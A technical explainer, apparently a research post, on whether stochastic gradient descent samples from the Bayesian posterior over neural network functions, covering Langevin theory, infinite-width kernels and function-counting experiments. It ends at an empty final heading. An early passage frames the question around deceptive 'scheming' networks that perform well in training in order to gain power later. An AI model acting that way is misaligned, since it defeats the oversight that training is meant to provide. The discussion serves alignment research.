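# Does stochastic gradient descent sample from the Bayesian posterior? Experiments on neural networks and what they imply for arguments about deceptive networks

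## What it means for training to sample from a posterior

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples, such as the correct labels for a collection of images. Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so countless settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Some of these settings classify new images well and others badly, but ordinary training routinely ends at a good one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) write in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the reasons are still unclear.

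Training might end at parameter settings that generalize well for either of two reasons. The training procedure may favor such settings (an "implicit bias"). Or they may fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so that even a procedure with no bias would usually land on one. The second explanation has a precise version, borrowed from Bayesian statistics, in which training ends at each possible function with a probability close to that function's posterior probability.

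The question matters for AI safety because a network with bad aims might also fit the training data. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that if good performance is a useful strategy for gaining power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a system to perform well, whereas the goals that lead to good performance without such a strategy are much more specific. A deceptive network gives the right outputs in training, so the training data alone cannot rule it out. Whether training produces one then depends on how it picks among the networks that fit the data, and some arguments about deception depend on how much weight each kind of network has among them.

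### Training and Bayesian inference

Write w for the full list of a network's weights and S for the training set. A loss function L(w) measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out in which direction the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves time by estimating the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Two training runs on the same data differ in their starting weights and batches, so they usually end at different weights.

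Bayesian inference has no starting point and takes no steps. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, lay out its ingredients. The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over weights that the statistician fixes before seeing any data, very often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one. The likelihood p(S|w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

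p(w|S) = p(S|w) p(w) / p(S)

The denominator p(S) adds up the numerator over all possible weights, so that the posterior sums to one. The posterior assigns high probability to weights that are likely under the prior and fit the data well. Sampling from it means drawing one setting of the weights at random according to these probabilities. A training run also produces one random setting of the weights, so it can be compared with a draw from the posterior.

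Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state the hypothesis bluntly: "Neural net training samples from the Bayesian posterior." If this were exactly true, the chance of ending at a given setting of the weights would depend only on the prior and the loss. Training would favour one of two equally good low-loss solutions only if it took up more of the weight space, and the choice of optimiser would make no difference. They think the hypothesis is likely false for real networks and use it as a starting point for weaker versions.

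### From weights to functions

Weights are an awkward thing to count. Swap two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, and the list of weights changes while the network computes exactly what it did before. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, therefore moved the question from weights to functions. Their parameter-function map M takes each setting w to the function that the network then computes. Many settings go to the same function, and some functions receive far more settings than others. Random weights thus produce a prior over functions:

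P(f) = ∫ I(M(w) = f) p(w) dw

The symbol I(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of random networks that compute f.

For a small enough network, one can measure P(f) by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, which makes 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights. Some functions came up many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The curve fitted to the counts implies that P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were the simple ones. Changing the distribution of the random weights had very little effect on the curve.

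Nobody can list a network's output on every possible image, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses a coarser definition of a function. Its main experiments sort images into two classes, with 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing, and consider only networks that make no errors on the training images. Two such networks compute the same function if they give the same labels to all 100 test images. This definition still allows 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions that fit the training data. Two networks that count as the same function can still behave quite differently on images outside the training and test sets.

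The posterior over functions follows from Bayes' rule again:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

In the simplest case, P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. P(S) is then the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data, and the posterior is the prior restricted to those functions and rescaled to sum to one. One could sample from it by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit, a method called "guess and check".

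The optimiser probability is the matching quantity for training:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫ Q(f|w₀, S) p₀(w₀) dw₀

Here p₀ is the distribution of the starting weights w₀, and Q(f|w₀, S) is the probability that a run from w₀ ends at a network that computes f. Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD by training between ten thousand and a million networks, each from new random weights, and counting how often each function appeared. They normally stopped a run after the first full pass at which the network classified the whole training set correctly. P_SGD depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the stopping rule.

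### A small example

Suppose that exactly three functions fit the training data, with prior probabilities of 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. These sum to 0.1, and the other 0.9 of the prior is on functions that get at least one training label wrong. Dividing each of the three priors by 0.1 gives posterior probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Now suppose that someone trains many networks and finds the three functions in 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the runs, which are also invented numbers.

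| Function | Prior | Posterior | Share of training runs | Training share ÷ posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.080 | 80% | 70% | 0.875 |
| f₂ | 0.015 | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| f₃ | 0.005 | 5% | 10% | 2.00 |

If training sampled exactly from the posterior, every ratio in the last column would be 1. Whether the actual numbers count as agreement depends on their use. The functions come in the same order in both columns, the correlation between the columns is 0.999, and changing the outcome of ten runs in every hundred would make the match perfect. Yet training produces f₃ twice as often as sampling from the posterior would. That hardly matters for predicting what a typical trained network does, but it matters to anyone worried about f₃ in particular. Real priors differ by many orders of magnitude rather than by a factor of sixteen, so the same twofold difference would look even smaller on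 a chart.

### Which posterior?

Researchers who compare SGD with "the exact posterior" can mean different distributions, depending on which likelihood they choose. Three choices are common.

The 0-1 likelihood, which the example used, demands a perfect fit and is indifferent to everything else. Guess and check samples from this posterior.

A Gaussian likelihood assumes that the labels are numbers that differ from the network's outputs by Gaussian noise. It is proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / 2σ²), where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and σ is the size of the noise. Its negative logarithm is the squared-error loss, up to constants. The Gaussian likelihood suits measurements better than categories. Suppose two classes have labels −1 and 1 and the cut-off is zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 1.8 both correctly classify an example labelled 1, but the likelihood penalises 1.8 more heavily because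 it is further from 1. The Gaussian likelihood is still mathematically convenient, and theorists continue to use it. For example, *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) builds its posterior on Gaussian noise.

The softmax function turns a network's raw outputs into class probabilities, and the softmax likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Among networks that classify every training image correctly, the softmax likelihood is higher for those that give the correct labels higher probabilities. For example, if two networks both classify ten training images correctly, but one gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.6, they have the same 0-1 likelihood. Their softmax likelihoods are about 0.90 and 0.006, a ratio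 of roughly 150.

So a study can find that SGD is close to one posterior without showing how far it is from another. In a single paper, Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian posterior as the comparison for networks trained on squared error and a 0-1 posterior for networks trained on cross-entropy. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) instead sampled from the softmax posterior of image classifiers.

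### Temperature and the most probable weights

A further knob, the temperature T, makes any posterior sharper or flatter. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, write the family of tempered posteriors as

p_T(w|S) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), with U(w) = −log p(S|w) − log p(w)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures magnify differences in density. If one setting of the weights has four times the posterior density of another at T = 1, it has 16 times the density at T = 1/2 and about a million times at T = 1/10. As Wenzel and colleagues point out, using T = 1/10 amounts to counting each training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. Bayesian theory doesn't justify this, but networks often predict better at T below 1, a finding called the "cold posterior effect".

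As T falls towards zero, all the probability gathers at the setting with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. Arbel and colleagues note that searching for this setting under a Gaussian prior is the same as ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. SGD can therefore also be seen as a search for the single most probable setting, and this view can lead to different answers from the sampling view. Suppose the posterior has a tall, thin peak that contains the MAP setting but only a tenth of the total probability, next to a low, wide plateau that contains the rest. A perfect search would always end on the peak, while a perfect sampler would end there one time in ten.

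### Three kinds of agreement

Even when a study has fixed its likelihood and temperature, "SGD behaves like the posterior" can mean that the two have the same average accuracy, that they make the same predictions, or that each function has the same probability under both. Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

Equal average accuracy is the weakest claim and the easiest to test. Pakman and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values. They estimated the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits the training set and compared it with the accuracy of trained networks. The gap generally shrank as the training set grew. For one network on handwritten digits, it fell from 27 percentage points with 30 training images to 7 points with 600. But even with no gap, training could produce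 particular functions more or less often than posterior sampling does. In the earlier example, if f₁ classifies ten test images correctly while f₂ and f₃ each get a different image wrong, posterior samples have an average error of 2 per cent. A training procedure that ended at f₁, f₂ and f₃ in 80, 5 and 15 per cent of its runs would have the same average error, although it would reach f₃ three times as often as posterior sampling does.

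This happens in real data too. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how an infinitely wide network changes under gradient descent with very small steps. The average errors on handwritten digits were close, at 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.69 per cent for the NTK, but about a third of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in ten million draws from the NTK.

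A stronger claim is that the predictions are equal, meaning that for each new input, the trained networks as a group would spread their answers over the labels just as posterior samples do. Izmailov and colleagues found that this can be false even when accuracy is good. Methods that approximate the posterior with less computation, such as averaging several separately trained networks, generalised well, but their predictive distributions differed measurably from those of the team's long-run posterior samples.

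Two groups of networks can have matching predictions on each input and still differ in the functions they contain, because they may differ in which mistakes occur together. Suppose that in one group, 90 per cent of networks classify two test images correctly, 5 per cent miss only the first and 5 per cent miss only the second. In another group, 95 per cent get both right and 5 per cent miss both. Each image has a 5 per cent error rate in both groups, but only the second group contains functions that miss both images. In their digit experiment, Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were close to independent, and in that case groups whose predictions match on each image will largely match in their functions too. That finding is specific to the task, though, and deceptive networks are a plausible exception because their bad behaviour would presumably appear on many inputs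 together.

If training and the posterior give each function the same probability, every ratio in the table above is 1. Where outputs are plain labels, this claim implies equal predictions and equal accuracy on the same test inputs. It also takes by far the most computation to check. Each extra test image splits the functions more finely, so any given function turns up less often. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs required, and they already needed up to a million with 100 test images.

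## Why SGD might sample from the posterior, and where the theory says it does not

The SGD update does not use a prior or a posterior, so any resemblance between training and Bayesian sampling needs an explanation. It could come from noise in the training path or from the random starting weights. A looser argument is based on the huge differences in how much of weight space each function occupies. Theorists can prove a match in a few idealised cases, and the proofs show fairly clearly how ordinary training would have to change to sample from the posterior.

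### Gradient descent with added noise

Let U(w) be the negative log posterior, as before, and change gradient descent so that every step also gives the weights a random kick:

w ← w − s ∇U(w) + √(2sT) ξ

Here s is a small step size, ξ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and T sets the strength of the noise. As s shrinks, the path approaches a solution of the Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a particle sliding downhill while molecules bump into it.

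To see where the weights settle, imagine a large crowd of such particles with density p(w). The slope carries the crowd downhill, which produces a flow of −p∇U. The kicks spread it from crowded places to empty ones, which produces a flow of −T∇p. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

p∇U + T∇p = 0

∇ log p = −∇U/T

p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

This is the tempered posterior at temperature T. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained in exactly this way, with full-batch gradients, weight decay and added Gaussian noise. The weight decay gives a prior whose variance is the noise strength T divided by the decay strength.

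In the Langevin picture, the distribution that training converges to does not depend on the starting weights. Weight decay determines its prior, whereas the prior over functions P(f) comes from the distribution of random starting weights. The two priors agree only if the weight decay is chosen to make them match. Without weight decay, the Langevin picture implies a flat prior over the weights.

### The effective temperature of SGD

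SGD is already noisy because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) analyze what happens if this noise replaces the random kicks.

Let N be the number of training examples and B the batch size, with the convention that the learning rate η multiplies the gradient of the mean loss U/N. Suppose for now that the gradients of single examples scatter around their mean with the same variance c in every direction. The average over a small batch then has variance c/B, and one step of SGD is roughly

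w ← w − (η/N) ∇U(w) + η √(c/B) ξ

This is the noisy update above with s = η/N. The kicks have the same size when 2sT = η²c/B, so

T = ηNc / 2B

With a learning rate of 0.1, 50,000 examples and batches of 100, for instance, T is 25c, so SGD would sample at T = 1 only if c were 0.04. Momentum, which carries a fraction m of each step into the next, divides ηN/B by 1 − m. Some writers define temperature using the mean loss instead of the sum, so their formula is ηc/2B and the posterior has temperature 1/N instead of 1.

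Setting T = 1 gives a learning rate of η = 2B/(Nc). Mandt and colleagues derive that this constant learning rate, with c averaged over all directions, brings SGD's long-run distribution closest to the posterior.

Smith and Le call ηN/B the "noise scale". They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 handwritten digits. Batches of 30 gave better test accuracy than full batches, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 images. These results are good evidence that test accuracy depends on ηN/B, but weak evidence for posterior sampling, because other noisy processes could depend on the same ratio. Smith and Le also say that SGD would follow the Langevin equation only if its noise were constant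 and equal in all directions.

### Where the Langevin picture breaks

The noise isn't equal in all directions. Replace the single number c by a covariance matrix C, and suppose that SGD hovers near a minimum where the mean loss is quadratic with curvature matrix H. Mandt and colleagues show that the weights then form a Gaussian cloud whose covariance Σ satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) C

The posterior near the same minimum has covariance H⁻¹/N. Substituting this into the equation shows that SGD's distribution matches the posterior only if C is a multiple of the identity matrix. But C is often closer to H. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, an online teaching page, notes that C ≈ H near the optimum of a model that can represent the true distribution of the data. In that case Σ = (η/2B) I, so SGD spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is wider along the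 flat ones. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the posterior is a hundred times wider along the second. SGD's temperature is then ten thousand times higher in the steep direction than in the flat one, and no learning rate can remove that difference. The teaching page reports a close match in a model with two parameters, but that model's two curvatures differ only by a factor of two, so the posterior is almost equally wide in both directions.

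Mandt and colleagues propose correcting this by multiplying each gradient by the matrix (2B/N) C⁻¹, which gives exact posterior samples under their assumptions. The number of entries in this matrix is the square of the number of weights, which they concede is impractical for many real problems. In a large network, C also has no inverse, because it is computed from only N gradients and so has rank below N. With a million weights and 10,000 examples, at least 990,000 independent directions get no noise at any given point, whereas a Langevin particle would move randomly along them.

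The noise also varies with the weights. If a network trained on squared error fits every label exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise is zero too, and SGD without weight decay stops at the first perfect fit it reaches. Before that point, uneven noise biases where SGD goes. Where U is flat, repeating the crowd calculation with a noise strength T(w) that depends on position gives a density proportional to 1/T(w), so the weights collect where the noise is weak. This is an implicit bias of SGD itself, and changing the temperature of the posterior doesn't reproduce it.

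The theory assumes constant noise and a quadratic loss. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a finding that these assumptions are often poor descriptions of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164. But SGD may still be close to the posterior when the quadratic theory fails. The teaching page describes a run of SGD on a mixture of two Gaussians, whose loss is far from quadratic. The theory predicts a cloud centred on the best-fitting parameters, (0.49, 0.14), but the run's average was (0.31, 0.20), much closer to the posterior mean of (0.34, 0.24).

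The Langevin result also describes the distribution only after the process has run long enough for its starting point not to matter, which can take very long. Mandt and colleagues point out that the time needed to leave a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. Because U is a sum over examples, even a low barrier in the mean loss is a high one in U. A barrier that adds 0.01 to the loss on each of 10,000 examples has a height of 100, and at T = 1 the waiting time scales with e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Training runs end long before that. Mingard and colleagues caution that arguments from statistical mechanics may hold only on prohibitively long time-scales.

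Making the noise smaller doesn't help, because the answer depends on which limit is taken first. Suppose two valleys are equally deep, but one is nine times as wide at the bottom, and half of the starting points lie on each side of the ridge between them.

- If the process runs forever at a fixed small T, it spends 90 per cent of its time in the wide valley. Lowering T afterwards leaves that share unchanged.
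- If T goes to zero first, every run slides down its own side of the ridge and stays there. The split is 50–50, however long anyone waits.

Algorithms that deliberately add Langevin noise have the same problem. Smaller steps bring their long-run distribution closer to the posterior, but the time needed to reach that distribution goes to infinity as the step size goes to zero.

Even so, a theory of the posterior can predict how ordinary training turns out. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention layer, the part of a language model that determines which other words each word draws on. Its task was to copy the previous item in a sequence. For the usual softmax version of attention, they calculated that the most probable attention pattern jumps from even attention to copying at around 300 training sequences. They found the transition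 both when they sampled from the posterior and when they trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD. Their theory does not show that an optimiser will reach the pattern the posterior favours, but Adam did in this small problem.

### Linear regression, where training can sample exactly

Gradient descent can sample from the posterior without any noise during training if the starting weights are drawn from the prior. For example, suppose a linear model has output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and an independent standard Gaussian prior on each weight. It is trained on one example, x = (1, 0), with a label of 3 and no label noise. In the posterior, w₁ is exactly 3 and w₂ is still a standard Gaussian. If both weights start at random values drawn from the prior, plain gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the example's gradient involves only w₁. Each run therefore produces an exact posterior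 sample, even though the descent is deterministic. If every run started at zero instead, they would all end at the posterior mean, (3, 0).

Noisy labels call for two additions. Let the labels y carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², let the prior on each weight have variance α², and let Φ be the table of training inputs, one row per example. Draw w₀ from the prior, add fresh Gaussian noise ε of variance σ² to the labels, and minimise

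‖y + ε − Φw‖²/σ² + ‖w − w₀‖²/α²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

w* = Λ⁻¹ (Φᵀ(y + ε)/σ² + w₀/α²), with Λ = ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/α²

Over the random draws, w* has mean Λ⁻¹Φᵀy/σ² and covariance Λ⁻¹ΛΛ⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹. As *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) sets out, these are the mean and covariance of the posterior. Both distributions are Gaussian, so they are the same. This trick is called "sample-then-optimise". Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented it for Bayesian linear models in 2017 at the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*, and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits it to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

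Unlike this recipe, ordinary training with weight decay doesn't add fresh noise to the labels, and it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the run's starting point.

Plain gradient descent also matches the posterior only if the prior has the same variance in every direction. Suppose w₁ and w₂ have prior mean 0 and prior variances 1 and 4, and a single noiseless example requires w₁ + w₂ = 5. Bayesian inference changes the more uncertain weight more, so the posterior for w₁ has mean 1 and variance 0.8. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, so over many runs initialized from the prior, w₁ ends with mean 2.5 and variance 1.25. Both methods fit the example perfectly but give different distributions over the weights. A similar mismatch occurs in wide neural networks.

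### Infinitely wide networks

Each output of a random, very wide network is a sum of many small random contributions, so in the limit of infinite width the outputs are jointly Gaussian. Write K(x, x′) for the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. This is the kernel of the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). For labels without noise, a posterior sample is a random initial function f₀ plus a correction:

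f(x) = f₀(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

Here X are the training inputs, K without arguments is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the matching formula for the weights of a linear model and shows that this formula is equivalent to sample-then-optimise.

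Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived what gradient descent does in the same limit. Individual weights move so little that the network behaves as a linear function of their changes. With squared error and small steps, a run that trains every layer to the end arrives at

f(x) = f₀(x) + θᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

The formula is the same except that the neural tangent kernel Θ replaces K in the correction. Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, so it measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at the other. The list θ is the counterpart of k. The random function f₀ still has covariance K, which causes the mismatch. Taking means and covariances over f₀ gives the first two rows below, where a prime marks the same quantity for a second input x′.

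| Procedure | Mean at x | Covariance between x and x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the NNGP | kᵀK⁻¹y | K(x, x′) − kᵀK⁻¹k′ |
| Gradient descent on all layers | θᵀΘ⁻¹y | K(x, x′) − θᵀΘ⁻¹k′ − kᵀΘ⁻¹θ′ + θᵀΘ⁻¹KΘ⁻¹θ′ |
| Gradient descent with an added random function | θᵀΘ⁻¹y | Θ(x, x′) − θᵀΘ⁻¹θ′ |

The means differ because the two kernels weight the training examples differently when predicting a new input. The spread can differ too. At each input, an ensemble of trained wide networks always varies at least as much as the NNGP posterior, because the posterior's correction leaves the least variance of all corrections that are linear in the training errors y − f₀(X).

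Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all layers doesn't sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model unless K and Θ are multiples of each other, as they are, for example, in a network without nonlinear activations or bias terms. If training changes only the last layer, Θ equals K and gradient descent samples from the NNGP posterior. Mingard and colleagues write more broadly that gradient descent in the tangent-kernel regime provably samples from the posterior by sample-then-optimise. On Lee and colleagues' analysis, this is wrong for training that changes every layer.

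In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain why standard training does not sample from a posterior. The kernel Θ is K plus a contribution from the layers before the last. Those layers affect how the function changes during training, but they add no matching variance to the function at the start. He and colleagues therefore add a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K to each network before training. This gives an exact posterior whose prior has kernel Θ (the table's third row), though it is still not the posterior of the original network. They prove that these ensembles make more cautious predictions than standard ones, so a standard ensemble is more spread out than the NNGP posterior and less spread out than the posterior under Θ.

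None of this establishes how large the difference is on real data. In the digit experiment described earlier, average errors were close, but many individual functions differed. Lee and colleagues found that their linear formulas tracked real networks well, including a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier. But in the infinite limit the kernels stay fixed, so the network can't adapt its internal features to the task, and this matters in practice. Göring and colleagues trained networks of width 512 with Langevin noise on a task where the label depends on only a few of the inputs. These networks began to learn abruptly at a critical amount of data, whereas the theory of the infinite network predicted a slow, smooth improvement. There is no comparable formula for the distribution that SGD produces in finite networks that learn features.

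### Basins of attraction

Mingard and colleagues offer a rougher argument that does not assume equilibrium or infinite width. The posterior probability of a function is proportional to its volume, the share of random weights that compute it. The optimiser probability depends on the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training usually reaches that function. In their image experiments, posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. If one function has vastly more volume than another, it seems reasonable to expect more starting points to lead to it.

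One can make this more exact by writing

log P_SGD(f|S) = log P_B(f|S) + log r(f)

where r(f) is the factor by which training favours f beyond its posterior probability. Suppose that r is unrelated to the posterior and that log₁₀ r has a standard deviation of 1, so that tenfold distortions are common. If log₁₀ P_B has a standard deviation of 10, the two log probabilities still have a correlation of 0.995. If it has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation drops to 0.71. The argument thus predicts agreement only where volumes differ enormously, and Mingard and colleagues did find a weaker match after they randomised some of the training labels, which makes the posterior less lopsided.

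The argument's weak point is that it does not limit how widely r varies, which matters in high dimensions. In a space of a million dimensions, making a ball's radius 0.023 per cent larger multiplies its volume by about 10¹⁰⁰. Small differences in the shape of the catchment areas could therefore change their sizes by a hundred orders of magnitude. The size of a catchment area also does not depend only on the volume it surrounds. Random weights almost never fit a large training set, so nearly every run begins outside all of these volumes, and the slopes in between determine where it goes. Mingard and colleagues call their argument heuristic and say that they would not expect the match for an arbitrary learner.

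Mingard and colleagues find a better analogy in evolutionary biology. Many gene sequences produce the same physical form, just as many weight settings compute the same function, and some forms have far more sequences than others. Evolution therefore tends to find the common forms first, which Schaper and Louis called the "arrival of the frequent" in 2014. If random mutation produces form A once in a thousand tries and form B once in a billion, A will almost certainly appear first, and if A is good enough to take over, the search may end before B appears. For the folded shapes of RNA molecules, the chance that evolution reaches a shape is roughly proportional to the share of random sequences that produce it, and Mingard and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in natural RNA.

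The analogy suits experiments that stop at the first perfect fit, since it concerns which function is reached first, not the long-run balance between functions. But mutation proposes changes blindly, like guess and check, whereas gradient descent follows a slope. Gradient descent can therefore reach a function with little volume first if the slope leads there quickly.

Something like this appears to happen in "grokking", where a network fits its training data early but generalises badly for a long time before suddenly improving. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study it in small networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On their account, the solution that generalises has the lower learning coefficient, meaning more volume close to the optimum, and so has most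 of the posterior probability. But training reaches a memorising solution first and leaves it only much later. Stopping these runs at the first perfect fit would therefore give mostly memorising networks, the opposite of what one would predict from the volumes.

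## Counting the functions that trained networks find

If the basin argument is right, training should mostly find the functions with the largest volumes. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on their seven-input network by counting how often training found each function and comparing the counts with the posterior probabilities. Mingard and colleagues later did the same for image classifiers. The counts and probabilities matched closely for the functions that training finds often, but they did not match well in several cases, some of which appear only in the appendices.

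### Why the common functions are simple

Rank the functions of the seven-input network by their probability under random weights, and the top of the curve closely follows Zipf's law, a pattern familiar from word frequencies:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The most common function should thus turn up in about 1.1 per cent of random networks, and the millionth most common in about one in 90 million. The estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude comes from extending this curve to all 2¹²⁸ functions, since ten billion draws are enough to measure only the most common functions.

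To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each possible input. They compressed the string with the Lempel–Ziv method, which breaks it into chunks and saves space when chunks repeat. The more chunks the method produces, the higher the function's complexity K. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of a logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

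They had expected this because of a bound from algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly one can describe an object:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The idea is that a common function must have a short description. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Anyone who knows the network's architecture can rank the functions by probability and then identify any of the top 1,000 with a ten-bit number. A function with a probability of one in a trillion may need 40 bits.

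The bound is only an upper limit, and a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it, so the skew is an empirical finding. The skew helps networks generalize only when the target function is simple. Trained networks made more errors on unseen inputs as the target became more complex, and on random targets they did no better than guessing.

### A first comparison with training

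Valle Pérez and colleagues then trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs. That left ten inputs, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fitted any one training set. Plain SGD failed to fit the data, so they used Adam and their own variant of SGD, which concentrates on examples the network has recently got wrong. They used the NNGP to calculate the Bayesian probabilities. Averaged over training sets, each function's probability was similar under training and under the NNGP, with some scatter.

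This match depended on the prior. It was good when the parameter that sets the spread of the random weights was 10, and significantly worse when it was 1. Changing the distribution of the weights had hardly altered the ranked curve, but the curve can keep its shape even when individual functions change rank.

The same paper contains an indirect test on larger networks. A "PAC-Bayes" bound limits the expected test error ε of a learner that samples from the posterior:

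−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The bound is tighter when the training labels are more probable under the prior. With 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, a convolutional network (a standard design for images) had an error of 2.3 per cent on handwritten digits, against a bound of 13.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the error was 32.0 per cent and the bound 48.5 per cent. The bound was higher on the harder task, as expected. But an error below the bound is weak evidence of posterior sampling, because a learner with a better bias than the posterior would also stay below it.

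An appendix gives weak evidence that SGD might be such a learner. After training, the variance of the weights was about a tenth of that in the prior. When the prior was given this smaller variance, the bounds rose above 50 per cent, too high to be useful for a choice between two classes. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that SGD may find better solutions than volume alone would predict, perhaps because it favours flat regions of the loss. They caution that the variance after training also depends on the shape of the region that fits the data.

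### A million networks trained on digits

Nobody can sample an image classifier's posterior by guess and check. With the 13.4 per cent bound for digits, the formula above gives a P(S) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, so random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the NNGP again. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times with SGD, discarded runs that never fitted the training set, and counted how often each function appeared, identifying functions by their labels on the 100 test images. To estimate P_B, they drew a million samples from the posterior of the matching NNGP, converted each output to a label by its sign, and counted the functions in the same way.

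The NNGP posterior has an exact formula only for squared error, where the likelihood is Gaussian. Mingard and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.002 to imitate a network that fits its labels almost exactly.

The 0-1 likelihood, used for networks trained on cross-entropy, has no such formula. Each training label rules out all outputs with the wrong sign, and after 10,000 of these constraints the distribution is no longer Gaussian. Expectation propagation (EP) approximates each constraint by a Gaussian factor. It takes one example at a time, replaces that example's factor with the exact constraint, and computes the mean and variance of the resulting distribution. It then chooses a new Gaussian factor that gives the same mean and variance, and cycles through the examples until the factors converge.

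EP also estimates the probability that the random network produces any particular list of labels. This probability is P(S) for the 10,000 training labels and P(f) for those labels together with a function's 100 test labels. The function's posterior probability is P(f)/P(S).

The EP estimates can be badly off. On networks small enough to check, EP sometimes gave probabilities that were far too low, although it ranked functions reasonably well. In the 2018 experiments, it had seemed to overestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues therefore multiplied the EP estimates for each task by a constant, so that they summed to one over the functions that the optimiser had found. The constant was 3.59 for digits and 115,000 for a task with film reviews. The squared-error comparisons are more trustworthy because they don't need this correction.

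### How close the match was

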